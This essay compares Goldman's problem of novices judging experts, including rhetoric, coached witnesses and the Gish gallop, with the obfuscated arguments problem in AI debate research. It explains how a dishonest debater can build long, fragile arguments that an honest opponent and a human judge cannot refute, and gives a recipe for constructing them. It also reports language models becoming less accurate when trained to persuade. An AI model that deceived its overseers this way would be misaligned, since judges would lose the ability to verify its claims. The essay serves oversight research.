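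Novices can also allow for polish they can see. Suppose a polished speaker has rates of r = 0.8 and s = 0.6 when rebutting, and a clumsy one has rates of r = 0.3 and s = 0.1. If the polished speaker clearly wins, the odds that she is right are only 1.7 to 1. If the clumsy speaker wins, the odds that he is right are 6 to 1, because he had little to help him besides the merits of his case. On these figures, the television audience should have discounted Köhler's quick wit and given Wichmann extra credit for any point he got across. Guerrero's coached witnesses are harder to allow for, since a good coach will try to make the performance look natural.

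### What lay listeners respond to

An article in The Jury Expert, a publication about trials, describes two standard psychological models of persuasion. According to both, an argument's content can persuade a listener only if she is able to understand it and motivated to pay attention. Otherwise she relies on cues outside the argument, such as who is speaking.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel tested this prediction on mock jurors in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996). The jurors watched a videotaped civil trial in which two scientists gave evidence on whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a plaintiff's illness. The researchers made four versions by varying the complexity of an expert's testimony and the strength of his credentials. When the testimony was complex, jurors found the expert more persuasive if his credentials were strong. When it was simpler, they relied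 mainly on its content, and credentials had little effect.

The experiment supports the critics' view that people stop judging content when it becomes too difficult. These jurors relied instead on credentials, which are on Goldman's list of evidence and may be a better guide than their own opinion of the science. The experiment did not test whether a polished manner would have swayed them as easily, so it does not show that people turn to rhetoric when they stop judging content.

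Scharrer and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of presentation in *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017). They gave laypeople real articles about scientific findings, some written for the public and others for experts. People agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them. Readers may have understood the popular articles better, so some of the added confidence could have been reasonable. But a simplified article leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge its claims. Scharrer and colleagues warn that easy explanations may lead people to underestimate how much they depend on experts.

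This puts a careful expert at a disadvantage in a public debate. Köhler's argument about smokers takes one sentence and needs no technical knowledge. Explaining why it fails means discussing how healthy smokers differ from ill people, and how dying quickly differs from falling ill over many years. An opponent who leaves out such complications may win agreement partly because listeners feel able to judge for themselves. The study did not include a rival speaker, though, and a good one might be able to explain simply what the easy argument omits.

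*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is the largest study to compare persuasiveness with accuracy. Its three experiments, with 76,977 people in Britain, tested 19 language models arguing about 707 political issues. The study measured how much the conversations changed people's opinions and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Additional training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions about how to persuade raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

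That finding is worse for the novice than Gorgias's boast, because his skill could serve either side, whereas the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since the models gained much of their influence by supplying a great deal of information, and a model that makes more claims may also make more mistakes. The models had no opponent to point out their errors, so the experiments leave open whether a competent opponent would prevent the loss of accuracy.

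DuVall (2026), in the master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a language model can count as a credible expert under limited conditions, but that trusting one automatically is unjustified. DuVall also argues that Goldman's criteria for expertise work well for people but fail to account for language models. Dialectical superiority seems especially hard to apply to them. Ben's silence suggests ignorance because a person who lacks an answer often hesitates or stops. But a language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, whether or not it has a good one, so never running out of replies is little evidence that it is right.

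## How obfuscated arguments defeat an honest debater

A flawed argument may survive a debate because the judge doesn't recognise a correct objection. But an honest debater can also lose to someone no more fluent or knowledgeable than he is, even when he is certain that his opponent's conclusion is false. To win, he has to say which step of the argument is wrong, and finding that step may take more work than he can do.

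In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described testing the debate game with people in all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no rule that would prevent it.

### The physics debates

The project began at OpenAI, and Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe its work in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood physics debated a question before a judge who didn't. One defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. Many of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because the floating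 ice already pushes aside its own weight of water.)

The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because a small improvement over some baseline would not show that honesty has a clear, systematic advantage.

The team recruited judges online, and some candidates paid little attention or reasoned badly, which could have spoiled the experiment. It therefore accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but did not know the subject, which made them good stand-ins for Goldman's novice.

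The team kept changing the rules as it found new ways for debaters to cheat, which at first were mostly evasive answers and ambiguous wording. Under the later rules, each debater supported an answer with a few claims, and the next round dealt with only one of them. Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a debater could give up a small part of his score to choose which one. If he reached a real mistake, he won and gained back more than he had given up, but if there was no mistake, he kept losing points. The rule helped the judge by using the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake was, so it could not help when neither debater knew.

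Barnes ran into that situation while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed the water had to squirt equally far from both if there was no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so its water should squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step failed.

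The honest debater had a simple argument for the right answer, and a judge might have preferred it. But Barnes and colleagues wanted the debate to end with one small claim that the judge could check. They did not want judges to compare the overall strength of two long arguments, because they doubted that this would work in subjects the judges do not understand.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree in which every claim rests on several smaller ones. Nobody could tell at the early branches which half of the tree contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require looking at every claim.

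This is weaker evidence than a count of wins and losses would be. Barnes told AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. The researchers had come up with several of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that people could get good at making them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) later wrote in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, which is a fair description of the Bernoulli debate. But the examples show only that people can make such arguments about physics, not how often those arguments would win.

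Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy in a debate might require more computation than any debater could do. In the experiments, this difficulty also seemed to arise in ordinary language, on questions very unlike the specially constructed puzzles of complexity theory.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

Suppose Alice presents an argument and Bob looks for errors in it, and both know that her conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano call the argument obfuscated if it meets three conditions. A small number of flawed steps make it invalid. It has so many steps that Bob is unlikely to find a flawed one by any simple search. And neither debater knows where the flaws are, so Bob can truthfully say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

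Alice therefore does not need to hide anything she knows. In ordinary language, such an argument can arise when someone supports a wrong answer with many plausible claims without knowing which are true. The conclusion depends on some claims that are false but sound just as plausible as the rest.

The first condition matters because an argument can be long without being fragile. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice defends a claim by saying that most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If she says that exactly 50 do, one bad paper among them overturns her majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. If he checks ten at random and only one of the 50 is bad, he has a 20% chance of finding it. If she says that 66 do but has no majority, at least 17 of them must be bad, and ten random checks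 will find one about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore still trust debate when an argument is short enough to search, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many errors.

A judge who rejects every long and fragile argument will reject some correct ones. Suppose that Alice is now honest and her conclusion is true, but an error in any of her argument's many steps would undermine it. Bob says that there is a mistake somewhere but that he can't tell where. The judge hears the same exchange as before, in which one debater says that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument and the other says that it is too high. She is unlikely to distinguish the honest argument from an obfuscated one by checking a few steps, because the steps she checks in the obfuscated one will almost certainly be correct too.

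Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for comparison, and had about 30 claims with less than half of each tree expanded. The biggest disagreement over the most detailed claims was between a debater who was almost 100% sure and one who was 96% sure. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Yet such small differences can decide the whole question. If an argument needs 30 steps and each independently has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 29%.

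Honest arguments also had weak points. In one about icebergs, Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the debate reached a particular claim, because its author had not thought carefully enough about which supporting quotations would be available. He would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

An obfuscated argument can be unlike the reasoning that led the debater to his opinion. Bob, for instance, reached his view of the two pipes by thinking about perpetual motion, and nobody would arrive at the wrong answer by first writing out a tree of 30 claims. But this difference doesn't reliably expose obfuscation, because an honest debater often has to depart from his own reasoning too. He may have taken a shortcut that experience has taught him to trust, and in front of a layperson he must either justify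 it or lay out the whole argument without it.

The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that his opponent would have found a flaw in the honest argument if it had one. If he could, the opponent's failure to name a flaw would count in favour of the honest argument. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why he might be unable to. The opponent might have missed a flaw even if there were one, the honest debater may not know whether the opponent would have found it, or he may know this only from an intuition built up over many examples, which he can't convey in a debate.

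This condition concerns what the judge knows about r, the chance that she accepts a rebuttal when an argument is flawed. Suppose that r is 0.8 for ordinary arguments and 0.01 for obfuscated ones, and that she never accepts a rebuttal of a sound argument. If she knows that an argument is ordinary, its survival multiplies the odds that it is sound by 1 / 0.2, or 5. If she cannot tell the kinds apart and expects half of all flawed arguments to be obfuscated, its survival multiplies the odds by only about 1.7. She should expect more than half, because a dishonest debater who can make both kinds will choose the kind for which she almost never accepts a rebuttal. As the share of flawed arguments that are obfuscated approaches 100%, the multiplier falls to about 1.01, so survival gives her almost no evidence that the honest debater's argument is sound.

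### A number that nobody can factor

To illustrate the problem, Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes, which are extremely hard to find. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself, which it does.

The honest debater can show that RSA-2048 is composite without finding its factors. There are tests that reveal whether a number is prime, and one simple test uses the fact that if n is prime and does not divide a, then a^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This proves that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. The honest debater reports the result of such a test on RSA-2048 and gives a proof that the test is reliable.

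The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

He concludes that it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that these claims cannot both be true, but he doesn't know which one to attack. If he had a reliable way to tell, he could factor the number by asking whether it has a prime factor below X, moving X up or down according to the answer, and repeating this until he found the smaller prime. For 91, learning that there is a prime factor below 8 but none below 7 would identify 7. For RSA-2048, about a thousand answers would be enough, since the smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits.

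The honest debater can therefore say only that, because his own proof is right, one of the two claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater responds in the same way to the proof that the test is reliable, saying he knows it contains a mistake but can't say where. If the debate continues into smaller steps, each side keeps reaching claims that its opponent calls slightly doubtful but cannot refute.

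*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the possible factors more finely, into many intervals, and claims that each contains no prime factor. At most two of those claims are false, because the number has only two prime factors. His opponent has no better way to find a false claim than to check every interval.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could then reason that an opponent would have found a mistake in the proof if there were one, while nobody could find a false claim about the factors even if there were one. Barnes added on the podcast that the proof is not very long.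 A judge could even adopt a rule against arguments that require the opponent to solve a famously hard problem.

The example shows that a debater can know an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. A judge in a physics debate has no such obvious warning that the argument is wrong. Even mathematicians have accepted incorrect proofs for years, so a long argument can look sound to experts and still contain an error that none of them has found.

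### A thousand claims with one false

A second example shows how few flaws such an argument needs. Alice wants to defend F, which both debaters know to be false. She picks a statement A that neither can settle and that seems about 50% likely, such as "the number of primes below 2^200 is even". She then claims that A is true and that A implies F.

In formal logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of her two claims, A and "A implies F", is false. Bob knows this, but he would have to know whether A is true to choose the right claim to attack.

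Alice can then support each claim in the same way, with two more uncertain statements, B and C. With ⇒ for "implies", she defends A by claiming B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. She defends A ⇒ F by claiming C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Taken together, the four new claims do imply F, so Bob can't object to the structure of the argument. Exactly one of them is false, as the possible cases show:

| Case | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
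|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the four cases are equally likely. The method never adds a second error, because it splits a true claim into two true claims and a false claim into one true and one false. Each further level doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false.

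After ten levels there are 2^10, or 1,024, claims at the bottom of the tree. Suppose the judge could recognise the false one if she looked at it, and checks ten claims at random. She finds it with probability 10 / 1,024, or about 1%, so r is about 0.01. She finds no error in a sound argument, so s is 0. The likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01

If she began 50% confident that the argument was sound, its survival should raise her confidence to about 50.2%. To raise r to 0.8, as in the earlier illustration, she would have to check about 820 of the 1,024 claims.

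A debate that follows a single branch is even less likely to find the error. In the debate about counting primes, Bob knew each time which half was wrong. Here he has to guess at every split, so after ten splits he has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the false claim. Alice only has to write out the branch he chooses. For ten more levels, she would need only ten more splits, but he would be searching among more than a million claims. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the problem, a dishonest debater can, with little computation, force an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem in order to win. Lying is then easier than refuting the lie, the reverse of what Irving and colleagues had hoped.

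The example is artificial, since a judge would wonder what prime numbers had to do with F. In the physics debates, the supporting claims concerned the problem at hand and sounded like ones an honest physicist might make, and more than one of them could be false. The calculation shows how the search can become hopeless, but it doesn't estimate r for real debates.

### What limited debaters can still prove

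The PSPACE theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could search the whole tree and always find the false claim, so no argument would be obfuscated for them. Real AI systems are limited, but Barnes and Christiano say the hope was that a system might represent a problem internally in clever ways that would take an exponentially long explanation to spell out in full. The debaters could then unpack only the parts that mattered for a person to check.

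Now suppose that the debaters' abilities are limited. They can count primes exactly in short ranges but can only estimate the number in long ones, though their estimates are right on average. They also know the exact total for one very long range. The dishonest debater adds eight to that total. He then estimates the number in each half of the range and adjusts both figures so that they add up to his false total. On average, each half is four too high, an error far too small for his opponent to detect with the same rough estimates. If a half is split in the same way, each of its parts is two too high on average.

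Once the ranges are short enough to count exactly, most of his figures will probably be right. If the excess ends up as errors in eight of 1,024 short ranges, an opponent who has to guess at each of ten splits will reach one of those eight about 0.8% of the time. Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem when they described it in early 2020.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a written proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the question. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may toss coins to decide what to look at, as long as his chance of error is small. Theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE. The project had hoped for even more than PSPACE, because one of its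 new rules had extended the original theorem to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs can be exponentially long.

In practice, debaters limited to MA must be able to write out the whole argument. The opponent can then read every step and point to a wrong one, and the judge needs to check only that step. Alternatively, both debaters can write out their full arguments, and a program trained to imitate a human checker can check them. The argument can still be far too long for a person to read, but it must be small compared with the computing power available for training. The debaters can no longer defend a vast argument by exploring one branch of it.

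*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how much longer this can make a debate. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that it understands but a person does not, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain in terms a person can check. The full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, Alice could write out her 1,000 steps, Bob could pick the wrong one, and she could explain only that one, for a total of 2,000. If Bob can't tell which step is wrong, they have to go through all million, and the debate is no shorter than the full explanation. A machine may be able to handle a million steps, but if the system relies on shortcuts it learned in training, the explanation a person could check might be as long as the training data.

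Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate to verify, but they do not measure how many. Later researchers have designed debate rules to address part of this problem, but Li and colleagues still describe obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for debaters who are equally powerful but limited.

### Knowledge that does not come as an argument

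Barnes and Christiano distinguish two broad ways of knowing something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or calculation. The other is to learn patterns from data and generalise from them. Debate is designed to check the first kind of knowledge, but an expert may have learned much of what she knows in the second way.

They think that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument, in a reasonable time, that shows a layperson why. An expert's reasoning may be short because it uses concepts that the layperson lacks. Without those concepts she has to give a much longer argument, and she may be no better than anyone else at spotting errors in it. She may also trust her concepts because they have worked many times, and have no argument for them from simpler principles.

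On the podcast, Barnes gave a physics example in which one debater says that a problem is best solved using conservation of energy, and the other wants to add up all the forces. The first has no logical proof that energy is the better approach, only experience of many problems in which it worked. This experience could also help her recognise an obfuscated argument, since she might notice that her opponent's approach was strangely messy. But a judge who has not solved those problems can't share her suspicion. Barnes said that she could sometimes tell that an argument about mechanics looked fishy, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

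An AI system could try to argue from experience by stating how many times it claims a rule of thumb worked in each half of its training data, and inviting its opponent to challenge either figure. The opponent could then split the disputed half again, as in the prime-counting debate. But neither debater is likely to remember how well the rule did on each example, because an efficient learner keeps the rule without storing those results. If the claimed total is wrong, the honest debater again has no way to know which half to challenge.

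If the judge simply accepts what the system has learned from data, patterns in that data can mislead them. Barnes imagines a system that learns to recognise dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands on snow. It may learn that a snowy background means a husky, and this rule will work on every photograph it was trained on. A person who knows nothing about breeds could still judge a rule about the dog's fur and ears more plausible than one about snow. She and Christiano were looking for ways to have a system express everything it learns in a form that people could inspect, so that they could make such judgements about all of it. She said she had no version in mind that seemed likely to work in practice.

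## The case that the two problems are one failure

Someone who believes a coached witness and someone who believes an obfuscated argument seem to make the same mistake. Each accepts an argument because nobody has refuted it, although it would probably have gone unrefuted even if it were wrong. If that is all there is to either problem, Goldman's critics and the researchers who tested AI debate found the same failure independently.

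Nobody seems to have defended this view in print. Some recent work applies Goldman's ideas about experts to AI, as DuVall did in asking whether a language model can count as an expert. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) uses Goldman's later account of expertise to examine when people should defer to AI systems. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) cites Goldman's 2001 paper alongside research on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to get around their safeguards. But the question of when to trust an AI system is broader than the question of what a judge learns from watching two of them argue.

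A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post came closer. The commenter summarized their finding, roughly, as that an expert can support a false claim with arguments that don't look suspicious and whose flaw an equally competent expert can't find. Barnes called this a great summary. Neither mentioned Goldman, though the summary nearly describes his two experts. So anyone arguing that the two problems are one failure has to combine premises that philosophers and AI researchers hold separately.

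### What the judge can observe

Goldman's novice can't check the experts' esoteric statements or tell how well they support a conclusion, so she watches whether each side answers the other. The judge in AI debate is in no better position. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) is about supervisors who can't find the truth on their own and experts who know it but may not report it.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) returns to the holiday debate, in which the debater recommending Alaska loses because it has no reply about the passport. A judge who believes that this debater is very good can take the loss as evidence that Alaska would have lost any other debate about the trip, and therefore that Bali is the right answer. Goldman's novice reasons in much the same way when Ben has no answer to Ada. The novice first concludes that Ada knows more, a step the AI researchers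 leave out, but both judges assume that a capable opponent would have given a good reply if there were one.

A coached witness and an obfuscated argument both defeat this reasoning. Ben may raise a correct objection and still lose, because Ada's smooth reply makes the objection look answered. Bob, the honest debater facing Alice's obfuscated argument, may have no specific objection to raise. In both debates, the judge wrongly concludes that there was no flaw.

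A judge may also face both problems at once. Barnes and Christiano looked at obfuscated arguments in free-form debates, without their strict rules. It was less clear there how much the arguments helped the dishonest debater, because he could also use ambiguous wording, draw attention away from weak points or deliberately misread the other side. A judge who picked the wrong winner in such a debate would have trouble telling whether rhetoric or obfuscation had misled her.

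### A counterexample to Goldman's indicator

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for making obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, following the pattern of their logic example. Alice picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. After many rounds, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support a false answer easily.

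Suppose a novice applies Goldman's test to a debate in which Alice follows this recipe. The test requires that Bob never rebut Alice's evidence, and he doesn't, because he can't find the flaw. It also requires Alice to answer Bob's evidence each time with what Goldman calls "an ostensible rebuttal or defeater". Alice can use the recipe for this too, since "Bob's premise is mistaken" is just another claim to defend. She then fits Goldman's definition of dialectical superiority exactly, even though both debaters know her answer is false.

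Goldman's defence against the coached witness, that he does not mean merely greater debating skill, doesn't help him here. Alice is no quicker or smoother than Bob, and the novice could read the whole exchange in plain prose. If the two swapped answers, Bob could use the recipe and Alice would be the one without a reply. One could call using such a recipe a debating skill, but the novice would then have to recognise an obfuscated argument before she could apply the test.

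Bob can still reply, as in the RSA-2048 example, that some step of Alice's argument must be wrong because his own argument is right. If the novice counts this as a rebuttal, neither side is superior and she learns nothing. Barnes and Christiano mostly describe this kind of deadlock. The counterexample therefore works only if the novice expects an objector to say what is wrong, as most listeners probably do.

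Goldman might also answer that his test is for finding out which of two experts knows more, and that Alice and Bob know equally much, so there is no greater expert to identify. But Alice could know less than Bob and still make plausible claims that he can't settle, which is all she needs.

Goldman already calls argumentative skill a non-conclusive indicator of expertise, so a single counterexample does little to weaken it. Obfuscated arguments would weaken it more if dishonest debaters could produce them at will, because the indicator would then fail most often in debates where someone is trying to mislead the novice. How often they can do this is unknown, and Irving has said that the later experiments lacked the statistical power to detect the problem.

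### When survival stops being evidence

*Confirmation bias* (2025) says that for debate to succeed, truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. In terms of the rebuttal rates, this means r must exceed s. Otherwise, a clear winner is no more likely to be right than wrong.

Rhetoric and obfuscation can both close this gap. A polished speaker can lower r and raise s, and an obfuscated argument lowers r. If the judge counts an objection as successful whenever Bob can't answer it, Alice's obfuscated objections to his sound arguments also raise s. If r were 0.01 and s were 0.3, to use invented numbers, the odds would be about 42 to 1 that a clear winner was wrong.

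Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, reach a similar condition for a person who questions a single AI system without an opponent. In their example, an organiser checks the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. A passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing a conflict, however the system answers. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J. If there are 1,000 requirements and a faulty schedule would violate only one, a passed check multiplies the odds that the schedule has no conflicts by only about 1.001, and the organiser would need about 700 passed checks, each drawn at random, to double those odds.

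Zhang and colleagues' guarantee against accepting a false claim also allows for people who carry out a check wrongly. A huge schedule can make a passed check nearly worthless even if the organiser never makes a mistake, and a confusing schedule can do the same by causing mistakes. One calculation covers both dangers, which supports the view that the two problems are one failure, although Zhang and colleagues need a separate number for each danger.

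In practice, r and s also do not have to meet. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people improved their judgements by following a debate. With a single adviser, accuracy did not improve (51.25% before and 48.75% after). The identity view is about why debate fails when it does, so debate can often work even if the view is correct.

### Reasons an expert cannot pass on

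In his answer to Hardwig, Goldman uses R for the expert's reasons for her conclusion, and R* for the novice's reasons for thinking that one expert has the better case. A debate is supposed to give the novice R* without R.

In the debate about the two water pipes, the honest side had a good R, since unequal jets would allow a perpetual motion machine. An honest debater in an obfuscated debate has no way to give the judge R*. If he could convince her that his opponent would have found any flaw in his argument, she would have a reason to trust it without following it.

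The viewers of the German debate on nitrogen oxides were in a similar position. Wichmann's R consisted of numbers and studies that the viewers couldn't assess. The usual signs of a good arguer gave them an R* that favoured Köhler.

Barnes added in her reply to the reader that an obfuscated argument may well look suspicious to an expert, but the problem remains unless the expert can explain why to the judge. Similarly, the doctor who competes with Gorgias before the assembly might know from treating patients that a proposed cure is dangerous, but be unable to convince the citizens.

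The parallel is closer for some experts than for others. Wichmann could have conveyed many of his reasons to a patient listener in a few afternoons, because researchers had written them down. Barnes worried about knowledge that an expert may be unable to turn into an argument, however much time she has.

The reader suggested holding another debate about whether the dishonest side's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the reasons for suspicion to be hard to defend there too. Levy finds the same regress in Goldman's advice to consult "meta-experts", people qualified to rate the experts. A novice who doesn't know which expert to trust needs some way to choose a meta-expert, and people who disagree about the experts are unlikely to agree about who should rate them.

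Levy claims that telling who argued better takes expertise in the subject, and this seems true of obfuscated arguments. To tell a long, sound argument about icebergs from a long, flawed one, a judge would need to know how complicated an honest physicist's argument normally is, and physicists are the people who know that. Levy also observes that the dishonest side in a dispute works to keep it difficult for outsiders. Climate contrarians, for instance, allege that the temperature record has been manipulated, which novices can hardly check. A debater who wanted to do the same would find an obfuscated argument very useful.

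A judge who knew as much physics as Bob would escape the regress. She would have the same reason he has for knowing that Alice's conclusion was false, so she would not have to find the mistake. Expertise would also protect her from Gorgias. But becoming an expert would end every difficulty a novice has with experts, so the fact that it would end these two is only weak evidence that they are the same.

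### Too many claims to answer

A speaker can also win by making more claims than an opponent has time to answer. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Eugenie Scott (1994) called this the "Gish gallop", after the creationist Duane Gish, who often debated biologists about evolution. Scott, who led the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, advised scientists against accepting such debates. In a definition the NCSE reported on its website in 2023, she stressed that the opponent cannot refute so much information in the time available.

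In one of Scott's examples, a creationist needs only one sentence to say that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould has admitted that fossils do not support gradual evolution. The biologist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how evolution's pace varies, not whether evolution happened, and that scientists judge a claim by the quality of its argument, not by the fame of the person making it. The creationist may have 45 minutes or an hour to add further claims. Even if the biologist deals with a handful of them, Scott says, listeners think "Yeah, but" and wonder about the one he left out. Some listeners would have sided with the creationist anyway, since the organisers recruited heavily from churches.

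A novice who applied Goldman's test would find most of the creationist's claims unanswered. As with obfuscation, the length of the case defeats the opponent, and a transcript would look just as one-sided as the live event. But the biologist knows what is wrong with the claims. Scott did not object to appearing with creationists on radio, where she could stop Gish after a claim and show that his model was faulty. For formal debates, she proposed one topic at a time, with ten minutes for an opening statement, five for a rebuttal and two for a reply. She reports that Gish's organisation, the Institute for Creation Research, refused to debate whenever it received this offer.

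A novice can also correct for a gallop. Suppose that r and s would normally be 0.8 and 0.1, but the opponent has time to address only one claim in six and chooses at random. Across all the claims, r falls to about 0.13 and s to about 0.02. The lack of an answer then multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by only about 1.13, which takes a novice from 50% to 53%. She would do better to ignore the claims he had no time for and judge by the ones he addressed. She could also pick one of the others herself and ask him about it. In a gallop he would probably show her an error, but in an obfuscated argument with one false step among 1,024, he would almost certainly have to admit that he found nothing wrong with the step she picked.

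The gallop is therefore not a pure case of either rhetoric or obfuscation. A supporter of the identity view could use it to connect the two by saying that the opponent always runs out of something before he can show the judge a flaw. In a gallop he lacks speaking time, and in an obfuscated debate he lacks the capacity to search. Against a better speaker, he loses the audience before it has understood him. This description fits all three cases, but it is so general that it also covers failures unrelated to rhetoric or obfuscation, such as an opponent losing his voice.

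### A shared symptom

The weakest point of the identity view is that two failures can look the same to a judge but have different causes. Suppose Ben, as before, finds 90% of flaws but convinces the judge of only a third of them, while Bob finds 30% and convinces the judge of all of them. In both debates, r is 0.3. If s is also the same, an unanswered argument should affect the judge's confidence equally in both.

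A course in public speaking could raise Ben's r to as much as 0.9, but it would not help Bob, who already convinces the judge of every flaw he finds. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the honest debater's difficulty as computational. Gorgias needed an audience that knew no medicine, but his brother, a doctor, did not face a computational difficulty because he did not have to search for anything.

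## The case that they are two different failures

If rhetoric and obfuscation were one failure, a remedy for one should usually work against the other. Coaching in public speaking looks like an exception, because it would help Ben but not Bob. One way to look for more is to change one condition of a debate at a time and see which problem remains.

The table gives the likely results of four such changes. In each row, everything else about the debate stays as it was.

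| Change to the debate | Rhetorical skill | Obfuscated arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Match the debaters' skill | Misleads the judge less | Still work |
| Make the judge immune to style, with perfect judgement of any single step | Misleads the judge less | Still work |
| Check every step | Misleads less if a machine checks, but perhaps not if a person does | Fail |
| Tell the honest debater where the flaw is | May still mislead the judge | Fail |

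### Equal debaters and a better judge

Suppose a clumsy honest debater faces a polished dishonest one. Under the invented rates used earlier, the judge accepts the honest debater's rebuttals of flawed arguments 30% of the time and the dishonest debater's rebuttals of sound arguments 60% of the time. The honest debater clearly wins 12% of these debates (0.3 × 0.4) and clearly loses 42% (0.7 × 0.6). He would win more often than he lost if the two were equally skilled: he would clearly win 32% and lose 12% if both were polished, and clearly win 27% and lose 7% if both were clumsy.

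The rhetorical problem might remain, because some false claims are easier to make persuasive than the truth. Even an equally quick opponent would have struggled to answer Köhler's point about smokers as briefly as he made it. Barnes and colleagues noticed a similar imbalance in their physics debates, where the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this account than when they presented their own, so the team had both sides present a case at the same time.

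Matching the debaters' skill helps much less against an obfuscated argument. When Barnes argued both sides of the debate about the two water pipes, the debaters had the same knowledge and eloquence, yet the honest side still could not find the mistake. That was one debate, and she might have found the mistake with more time. But the logic example shows why equal ability may not be enough. Suppose that one of Alice's 1,024 claims is false and Bob can check ten. If both debaters become twice as capable, Bob can check 20, but Alice can make 2,048 claims by adding one level to her tree, so his chance of finding the false one is still about 1%.

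A better judge would help Ben, the expert who finds 90% of flaws but gets the judge to see only a third of those. If she recognised every real flaw he pointed out, r would rise from 0.3 to 0.9. If she also stopped accepting rebuttals of sound arguments, s would fall to 0. Surviving Ben's criticism would then multiply the odds that an argument is sound by ten. Bob would gain nothing, because the calculation that gave him a 1% chance already assumed a judge who recognises a false claim whenever she looks at it and never sees an error in a sound argument.

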